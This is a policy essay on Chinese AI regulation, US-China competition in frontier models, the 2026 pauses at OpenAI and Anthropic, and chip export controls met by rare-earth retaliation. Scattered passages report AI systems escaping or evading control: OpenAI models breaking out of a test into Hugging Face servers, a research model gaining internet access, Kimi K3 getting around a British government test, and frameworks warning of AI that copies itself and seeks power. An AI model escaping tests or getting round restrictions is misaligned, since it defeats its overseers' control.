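In May 2026 the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes the national legislature's plan for the year, under which officials are to continue research and drafting. The plan gives no date for legislators to debate a bill.

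On 31 July a spokesman for the planning agency celebrated new open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot and more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese models worldwide. In the same statement he promised to speed up work on the AI law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, another official at the agency, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation, with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

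The July statement is what the theory of confidence and control would predict, but the law may not make the rules stricter. The promises come from the agency whose influence grew as the 2023 measures softened, and the experts whom Legal Daily interviewed want the law to emphasize encouraging innovation. Such a law could tidy up the existing rules, add subsidies and access to data, and require developers to do little more than they do already.

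### Content control and safety

Counting Chinese AI rules is a poor way to compare China with California or the EU, because a chatbot can pass every political test and still help someone make a pathogen. Singer told The New York Times that California's law makes companies plan for an AI system that escapes human control or causes many deaths, while China's rules focus on information control and data protection.

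The 2023 measures exempt research, so a laboratory can train a very capable model, use it internally and let it write code without triggering them. They apply only once the model serves the Chinese public, and accidents involving loss of control may well happen before then. The measures also do not cover a company that publishes a model's weights for foreigners to download but runs no service in China. The Chinese rules therefore probably slow product launches more than frontier model development, and China's progress under them is weak evidence that safety rules for laboratories would not slow American development.

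The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which causes confusion about what "safety" covers. A benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, includes answers about territorial sovereignty and major national policies under "content safety". Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) conclude in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Beijing has so far treated model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security".

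That is a fair description of the binding rules, but it omits how much official attention loss of control now gets. A safety framework published under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance in September 2024 already included the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The second version, a year later, added a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". In 张's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), an interview, Nicolas Miailhe of the group AI Safety Connect welcomed the third version, of September 2026, for covering both loss of control and malicious users. Sixteen Chinese companies had also made safety commitments around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough, similar to those that companies from around the world made in Seoul in 2024. However, the frameworks and the commitments are voluntary.

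On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide. In one sentence, 青原 warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.

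The rest of the essay is more conventional and devotes much more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, the slowness of international negotiations and the harm done by one-sided export controls. 青原 wants AI to stay under human control, but also wants industry to have room to experiment and opposes a single regulatory model for every country. The essay recommends that rival powers start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It does not propose slowing down, and jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy.

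The dates suggest that China's concern about losing control of AI is at least partly sincere. Its official framework included the risk before DeepSeek made China confident, and long before the issue was useful in talks with Washington. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and lower-level officials are unlikely to dismiss that as rhetoric. That August, the Chinese model Kimi K3, made by Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test, which gave them a reason to worry.

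But officials and state media also use the subject against rivals. That same July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, accused the United States of neglecting safety. It cited as proof an incident in which OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into the servers of the company Hugging Face. It also faulted the EU for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation, implying that China takes a sensible middle course. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models endangered China's critical infrastructure. When Anthropic called for slower development, the state newspaper *Global Times* dismissed the idea as a Cold War tactic.

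Chinese leaders therefore seem to believe that advanced AI could escape control and that China must not develop it more slowly than the United States. The agent guidelines and the ethics reviews fit both beliefs, since they call for precautions without limiting how capable a model may become. A binding duty to test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, with a power to stop their training, would be better evidence that safety had started to outweigh speed. If the general AI law contained such a duty, China would be stricter on that point than California is now.

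### Writing rules for other countries

China also wants to influence other countries' rules. In 2023 it launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, in 2024 a plan to help developing countries build AI capacity, and in 2025 a global action plan. It also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in 2025, which was founded in Shanghai in 2026. Singapore has been considering an invitation to join, according to The Straits Times.

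China offers poorer countries computing power, training, simpler AI tools and a say in the rules. 青原 supports this offer by citing a World Bank estimate that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models. That estimate is hard to reconcile with China's strong second place in Stanford HAI's count of notable models, but most developing countries have no frontier model by any count.

Technical standards are a less visible way to gain influence. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 29 of the 78 standards cover general matters such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. The figures come from China's market regulator and don't show how many of the standards anyone follows. International standards are normally voluntary until a law or a large buyer requires them. European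 standards bodies would have to approve a Chinese-led standard before it could count under the EU's AI Act.

Wong and Fedasiuk see all of this as another form of competition. They argue that a country that sets standards gives its own companies an advantage, because foreign competitors have to adapt their products. Cheap open-weight models add to this advantage, since a government that builds its services on Chinese models has a reason to adopt rules that suit them. They fear this would make exporting easier for Chinese companies and raise costs for American ones.

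Wong and Fedasiuk are right about at least one of the motives, but the size of the danger is less certain. They themselves cite the view that China's engagement has been more performance than substance. If so, it may win Beijing friends without harming American companies much. The larger risk to those companies would come from governments that copy China's registration and content rules. American developers would then have to censor or leave, as Google once had to in China. Examples of such copying would be much better evidence of the danger than a count of initiatives.

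A state competing to write the world's rules has a reason to propose more of them, not to weaken them as it would in a race to the bottom. It also has a reason to favor rules that its own companies already meet. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to join the negotiations and compete there. Washington has mostly kept its distance from multilateral bodies, which makes it easier for China to present itself as the power that takes governance seriously.

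## Chinese models close the gap while American laboratories pause

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model that works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model four months earlier with o1-preview but kept the details secret, while DeepSeek published its method. R1 was the first Chinese model to visibly alarm American companies and politicians, so it is a good starting point for examining whether rivalry between countries speeds up AI development.

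### What R1 showed and who hurried

DeepSeek trained R1 mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens the approaches that produced correct answers. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason by this method without first training on worked solutions. Other developers could see that the step OpenAI had kept secret was fairly simple.

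The cost got more attention. DeepSeek had put the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, at about $5.6 million. Many journalists compared this with American companies' whole budgets, although it left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs. Test scores are consistent with his estimate of the gap. In an average of four benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, with the best result of the period set to 100, V3 scores 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is seven months older, scores 95.5.

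Investors panicked anyway, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring some releases forward. His promise is unusually direct evidence that a Chinese model led an American company to speed up its releases.

The largest American investments can't have been a response to R1. Microsoft had announced $80 billion for data centres on 3 January, and OpenAI and its partners presented Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1 came out. Western governments mostly reacted by restricting DeepSeek. Several American states and agencies banned it from official devices, and Italy's privacy regulator blocked its app. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that the three to five American companies able to build models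 at or near the frontier now had one Chinese competitor. He thought this made controls on chip exports even more important. In China, Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs, and local governments rushed to use the company's models.

### How long the American lead is

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lead in days. For each open-weight model, he counts the days between the publication of its weights and the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on an index that combines many tests. R1 was 130 days behind o1-preview. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was 95 days behind the first closed model to match it. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

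By 3 December the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro had risen to 93 days, or about three months. The lag grows by a day every day until the next good open model comes out, so a single measurement depends a lot on its date. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over 2026. It finds that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on its own index of general ability.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models using an Epoch AI index of hacking skills. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This lag is longer than Raschka's figure partly because Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

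The lag also depends on the kind of task. In July AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that an earlier GLM model matched a four-month-old American model on short hacking tasks, but only a seven-month-old one on long attacks through a simulated network. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so China gained ground. The lag has roughly held since July, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), in which the Chinese model matched an American one from June.

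Public tests probably make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are secret. Developers can deliberately tune their models to public questions, or the questions can leak into the training data. The comparison also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, which makes it harder to say that China has been catching up steadily since then.

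Even the choice of index can change how close Chinese models appear to be. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot launched the model in October, it ranked second in the world, behind Claude Opus 5.5, on another index from the benchmarking firm Raschka relies on. On the index Raschka used, it only tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which it had beaten on the other index.

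These measures cover only released models. If American laboratories hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese laboratories do, the real lead is longer than the measured one. Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than 6–12 months. His estimate is less precise than Raschka's but may account for some unreleased models.

A model half a year behind can still do damage. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

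### How followers catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to read what the leader publishes. American companies publish less than they used to, but a follower also learns a lot from knowing that something works. Open weights also help, because a Chinese developer can start from a competitor's model instead of training one from scratch.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek openly used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1 model, to train smaller models to reason. A company can also distill a rival's model by collecting its answers to many questions, though this usually violates the rival's terms of use. Distillation saves compute because the new model doesn't have to discover good answers by trial and error. Matt Sheehan thinks Chinese companies depend on it because they are short of computing power, according to ChinaTechNews's *AI regulation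 could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026).

Companies also hire each other's staff. In 2025, ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, to lead basic research on its models. The last route is theft. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined foreign state, so China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company builds one.

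Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from borrowing from American models and how much from its own inventions. *America First*, an essay written after the release of Kimi K3, argues that the model borrowed something from American ones, but adds that Chinese laboratories also invented techniques that American laboratories now use. The essay calls its argument speculation and suggests measuring how much each foreign release depends on American models.

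### If the leader slows down

In Gan's model, a follower slows down when the leader does. ChinaTechNews describes an analysis that makes the same point by comparing the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the raw American lead is 4–8 months, but that China would need about a year to close it if the United States halted. On those figures, China on its own would advance at between one third and two thirds of its present speed, so a three-month American halt would shorten the lead by one to two months instead of three.

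The water skier comparison is flawed in one respect, because a Chinese laboratory could overtake the American ones. It has its own researchers and chips, so it would keep advancing during a long American pause, though more slowly. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the political version of this objection.

The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. This works only if the US government notices in time. Because the best models on both sides may be secret, it could easily notice a few months late, and a few months is most of the American lead.

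Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is compute, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make its research 1.9 times as fast even if the two had equally good models. The gain is smaller than the difference in compute because not all of the extra experiments help. An American company that let a Chinese rival catch up could therefore pull ahead again.

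Parrack considers the objection that China could respond by pooling its compute in one national project. Even then, an American company with a quarter of US compute would have more than twice as much as all of China. The argument's more serious weakness is that it depends on export controls working for as long as the slowdown lasts.

Slower training at American companies would also affect China differently from slower releases. A Chinese company can distil only from a model it can use, so withholding a finished model hurts it immediately. If an American company delays training but keeps selling its current models, Chinese developers can keep distilling from those for months.

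### Racing for something else

All of this assumes that Chinese companies are racing towards the same goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities push them to compete in other ways, especially on efficiency and adoption. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this. It targets more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no date for superintelligence.

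Scarce compute also pushes companies to release their weights. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve them all. By publishing the weights, it let other companies run the model on their own machines. Open release may therefore be a sensible way to win users without owning enough chips, rather than an act of generosity or ideology. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the long-term position of open models as more a question of economics than of ability.

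But the races for adoption and capability overlap. DeepSeek's founder has said for years that his goal is artificial general intelligence, and Moonshot would be unlikely to have built a 2.8-trillion-parameter model if it only wanted something cheap and good enough. Brookings is probably right about what the Chinese state rewards, though its account of what the most ambitious Chinese laboratories want is less convincing.

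### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused work on its models in the second half of 2026, when fear of China should have made American companies least willing to do so. This suggests that such fear did not set the pace of American AI. In July, analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) said Kimi K3 could cut the American lead to weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. It stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also cancelled a release at the end of September.

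These pauses were emergency stops. Parrack reports that the Hugging Face break-in was one of several incidents that summer, and that OpenAI later warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. He attributes the lost time to the laboratories having moved too fast. If he is right, they might have advanced at least as quickly overall at a steadier pace.

Anthropic's slowdown was more deliberate. On 12 September its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons to slow down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators and that democratic countries agree on limits, then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

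On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage stating that no incident prompted the delay. One reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on later stages, as it might have done anyway, which outsiders can't easily check.

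Even if the delay is entirely real, it may not achieve much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the six-week delay, so the next model will presumably start training in January with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

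In its other experiment, which could have a larger effect, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. According to Lifland, doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60–90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Waiting slows progress more because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next.

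The pauses are weak evidence of how much China depends on the leader. Moonshot released a better model three weeks after OpenAI's second pause ended, and its lag was shorter than before. This doesn't establish that Chinese progress can continue without American progress, because Moonshot had probably done most of the training by then. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September, so Chinese developers had a new American model to learn from while OpenAI was dealing with its agents. A fair test would require all the leading American companies to stop for several months.

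### What companies and governments said about China

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause, and his first reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He does want talks with China, together with strict export controls. Anthropic has long held a similar position, that democracies must lead and that their large advantage in compute should keep them ahead if they don't waste it. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause depended on both American and Chinese laboratories taking part.

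OpenAI had cited the Chinese threat in arguing against state AI laws, but it still paused when its own models got out. In July 2026 Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, attacked open-weight models like those Moonshot publishes, saying that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism".

Trump opposed slowing AI development. In September he wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and named China as the main threat to an American victory. He then told the United Nations that his government rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. China's commerce ministry also objected to Amodei's plan. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry called his essay further proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony. The ministry had an obvious reason to object, since the essay asked China to cooperate while asking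 Washington to deny China chips.

However, Trump's government has not always put speed first in its race with China. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). But withholding a model from customers doesn't prevent its developer from using it to build the next one.

### Rivalry between companies and rivalry between states

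Rivalry between American companies seems to influence the speed of development more than competition with China does, since those companies are closer to each other than China is to them. When Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", he explained that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and mentioned the Chinese only in brackets. In his September essay, he blames "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who doesn't trust Amodei to set the pace, agrees with him about these incentives and describes a race for market share and investors' money. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a general slowdown might suit it.

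The companies' behaviour also suggests that China was not their main reason for hurrying. Parekh reports that within a day of Amodei's first essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, although no Chinese company had promised anything. Agreeing committed them to little, and only Anthropic followed with a planned delay. But if they had been hurrying mainly because of China, they should have found it much harder to accept a proposal to slow down together at home.

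R1 is the best evidence that competition with China speeds up American laboratories, since OpenAI moved up some releases because of it. But Altman was responding to a company that had just offered his customers a free alternative, and he might have done the same if that company had been French.

Even if American companies hurry mostly because of each other, the rivalry with China makes it harder for them to slow down and stay slow. Without a common rule, a company that slows down would lose ground to its competitors, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's help. Trump's argument about China gives the government a reason to refuse that help.

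## American chip controls and Chinese retaliation

Since October 2022 the United States has used its control over AI chips to hold China back. China has responded by using its control over rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and for some of the thin films inside chips. The dispute is the best-documented case of concentrated control leading to hostile acts between states. It has hurt companies in both countries and halted production at a car factory in a third, but so far neither government has gone beyond economic coercion.

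### Who can close each stage

A company such as Nvidia uses specialised software to design an AI chip. A factory then prints the design onto silicon with ultraviolet light, one layer at a time, and a packaging plant joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. At the highest quality, one to three companies dominate each step.

| Stage | Main companies | Governments that can close it |
|---|---|---|
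| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Lithography (printing) machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Refined rare earths | Chinese refiners | China |

The United States makes few of the goods but appears in five of the six rows because its rules also cover foreign goods that depend on American technology. ASML's best machines, for example, contain light sources from San Diego. China also dominates its row, refining more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

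The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this sort of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Their examples included the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments.

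Farrell and Newman add that a state needs laws and agencies capable of using the hub. China dominated the supply of rare earths long before it had these. During a dispute with Japan in 2010, shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped without any published order. China passed an export control law in 2020 and issued detailed regulations in 2024. By 2025 it could restrict exports openly and far more precisely than it once had through informal pressure.

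### The controls before autumn 2025

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon sold China the H800, which kept the processing speed of its best chip but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

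On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped its test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and judged chips mainly by processing power, which brought the H800 under the controls. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS also added 13 Chinese chip developers and subsidiaries to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to the foreign organisations on this list. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the processing power of its best chips at the time. This made it poor for training models, but its very fast memory made it good for running them.

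Trump's government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Nvidia had lobbied hard for the reversal, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it was also part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. China had begun to require export licences for seven rare earths that April, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs, and a shortage of magnets closed a Ford factory in Chicago for a week in May. Washington stopped sales of chip design software to China in late May, then allowed them again in early July. The United States had therefore lifted two controls at least partly to get magnets, months before the larger confrontation in the autumn.

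### The exchange of autumn 2025

American and Chinese negotiators met in Madrid in mid-September 2025 to extend a truce over tariffs. During the talks, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the country's anti-monopoly law, according to Daily Sabah's *China 'not afraid' of trade war amid rare earths dispute with US*.

On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by companies on the list (Federal Register, 2025). Until then, a Chinese company on the list could often buy American goods through a subsidiary that wasn't. The rule applied immediately, with exceptions lasting up to 60 days (BIS, 2025). Caixin (2025) put the number of Chinese companies affected at 20,000.

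On 9 October 2025, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, published six notices covering rare earths, batteries and superhard materials. CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* reports that this was the first time China had formally applied its export controls outside its borders. Under the most far-reaching notice, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign factory would need a Chinese permit to export certain magnets and chipmaking materials, or parts containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value.

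Under the notice, MOFCOM would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, a category that includes every leading AI chip, and on exports for AI research with potential military uses. It would normally refuse exports to foreign military users and to companies on China's own lists and their subsidiaries, using the same 50% standard as the Affiliates Rule. ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying its Dutch and American allies for alternatives, according to an anonymous source cited in Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths*.

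On 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and limits on software exports, as Ma (2025) reported. The same day, China's market regulator announced an investigation into the American chip designer Qualcomm. Two days later MOFCOM accused the United States of a "double standard", noting that the American control list covered more than 3,000 items and the Chinese one about 900. It said of a trade war, "we do not want it, but we are not afraid of it". It also promised licences for all compliant civilian exports, which left room for a deal. On 14 October the two countries started charging port fees on each other's ships.

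Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce. In the main exchange, according to MOFCOM, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for China suspending its controls of 9 October. Each side also suspended its port fees. The United States halved a 20% tariff that Trump had imposed over fentanyl. China promised to buy soybeans and end its investigations of American chip companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

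The steps were less severe in practice than on paper. The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks, but China's rules on foreign-made goods were not due to start until 1 December and Trump's tariff until 1 November, so neither took effect. These delays made the harshest measures threats that each side could withdraw in return for concessions. A ministry can also suspend an export rule by issuing a short notice, which makes such rules easier to reverse than military action.

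The exchange is a good example of a security dilemma. BIS saw the Affiliates Rule as closing a loophole and modelled the 50% standard on longstanding Treasury practice. MOFCOM saw an "arbitrary" expansion that affected thousands of companies just after productive talks. MOFCOM then called its own controls a normal refinement of Chinese law, but Washington treated them as an attack on the world economy.

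MOFCOM probably had the Chinese measures ready before the Affiliates Rule and was waiting for a reason to use them. Geopolitechs traces their legal basis to regulations from October 2024, and MOFCOM can hardly have drafted six technical notices in the ten days after the American rule, most of which fell in a national holiday. The rule therefore explains the timing of the measures better than their content.

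Neither government is known to have answered with sabotage. On 19 October China's state security ministry accused the American National Security Agency of hacking its national time service, but the intrusions it described had begun in 2022. Escalating to an attack would have been pointless for both sides because it would not have produced any chips or magnets. Each could also do the other serious economic harm, which made a bargain attractive. A state without anything like China's rare earths would have had fewer good options, so this case is limited evidence about how weaker states would respond to a similar cutoff.

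### Nexperia

The Dutch company Nexperia makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and are unrelated to frontier AI. Carmakers use hundreds of them in every vehicle. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule extended the same restrictions to Nexperia.

On 30 September 2025, a day after that rule came out, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to give himself the power to block decisions at Nexperia. He said he feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving production and knowledge out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive in early October. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package about 70% of the chips the company makes in Europe. European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production, and Honda shut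 a factory in Mexico.

The Dutch government denied acting on American orders, but court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions. The Dutch had their own reasons to distrust the chief executive at the time, and American pressure probably made them more willing to act.

Washington and Beijing reached the settlement. The White House's account of the truce included a Chinese promise to let trade from Nexperia's plants resume, and the South China Morning Post's *Trump-Xi deal* reported the same commitment. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. Being home to ASML gave the Netherlands little protection when China withheld some of the cheapest chips in the industry. Even a technologically simple product can be a chokepoint if buyers cannot easily replace it before stocks run out.

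### A truce with new controls

The two governments disagree about how much China gave up. The White House said general licences for American buyers would amount to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". China's commerce ministry mentioned only the measures of 9 October. Global Rift reports that exporters still need case-by-case licences for the seven rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, including the dysprosium and terbium in high-performance magnets. China also suspended some older measures but kept the controls that had hurt Ford.

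The United States loosened its chip controls soon afterwards. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could apply to sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, but now considers them case by case. Exports of a given chip to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and they must not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer has to check who uses the chips remotely, and the seller has to give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places. This last condition is an example of the panopticon effect, because the United States learns who is using its chips in return for selling them.

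An American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment. Chips made in Taiwan therefore pass through the United States, where they are presumably subject to a new 25% tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). If the US government takes a quarter of the price, China has some reason to think that the controls are negotiable. Supporters of the sales argue that selling the chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, which would preserve the United States' ability to restrict their supply later.

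On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any foreign country need licences for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent chips in somebody else's data centre, in Malaysia for instance, because the controls applied to moving hardware, not using it over the internet.

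BIS (2026) announced a rule on 15 November to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. It took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies "significant" computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200s, which is enough to run a popular product but far too few to train a frontier model. BIS also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. The rule formally repeals most of the Biden government's unenforced "diffusion" rule of January 2025.

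The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, fear of retaliation had already weakened enforcement. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which fits reports of a quarrel between the Treasury and Lutnick's department.

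China did not retaliate at once. On 24 November, five days after the rule took effect, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026). The main truce ends sooner, on 10 January 2027. China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls by two months on 9 November, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (AsiaOne, 2026), and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) set the same expiry date for the American side. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February to get a licence, so the new rule will start to restrict them about a month after the truce is due to end.

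### Could the trade war explain it?

The tariff war is a serious rival explanation. Trump raised tariffs on many countries that have no frontier AI. In April 2025, the new tariffs the United States and China put on each other briefly exceeded 100%, according to Michigan Public's *China vows to stand firm against Trump's 100% tariff threat* (2025). China's first rare-earth licences that month were a response to those tariffs, not to a chip rule. The October truce covered soybeans, fentanyl, shipping and TikTok as well as technology. Even the Affiliates Rule applied to many listed companies that had no connection with AI.

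The events before Trump's return to office are better evidence that China was retaliating for chip controls, because there was no comparable tariff fight at the time. On 30 June 2023 the Netherlands published limits on exports of lithography machines, which the United States had been urging it to adopt. Three days later China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory and added 140 entities to its Entity List. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

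Chip controls alone were therefore enough to provoke China to retaliate by restricting mineral exports. The trade war made the 2025 exchange larger, and the tariff threat made it more dangerous. But the trade war also made a settlement easier, because negotiators could bargain over tariffs and soybeans as well as chips.

Concentration is also only part of the cause. South Korea's government has not used its companies' dominance in memory chips to coerce China. The United States had both the means to coerce China and a rivalry that gave it a reason to do so. The usual worry is that a state left behind will act aggressively, but in this case the dominant state acted first and the state it had shut out responded.

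### Would Taiwan's factories prevent a war or cause one?

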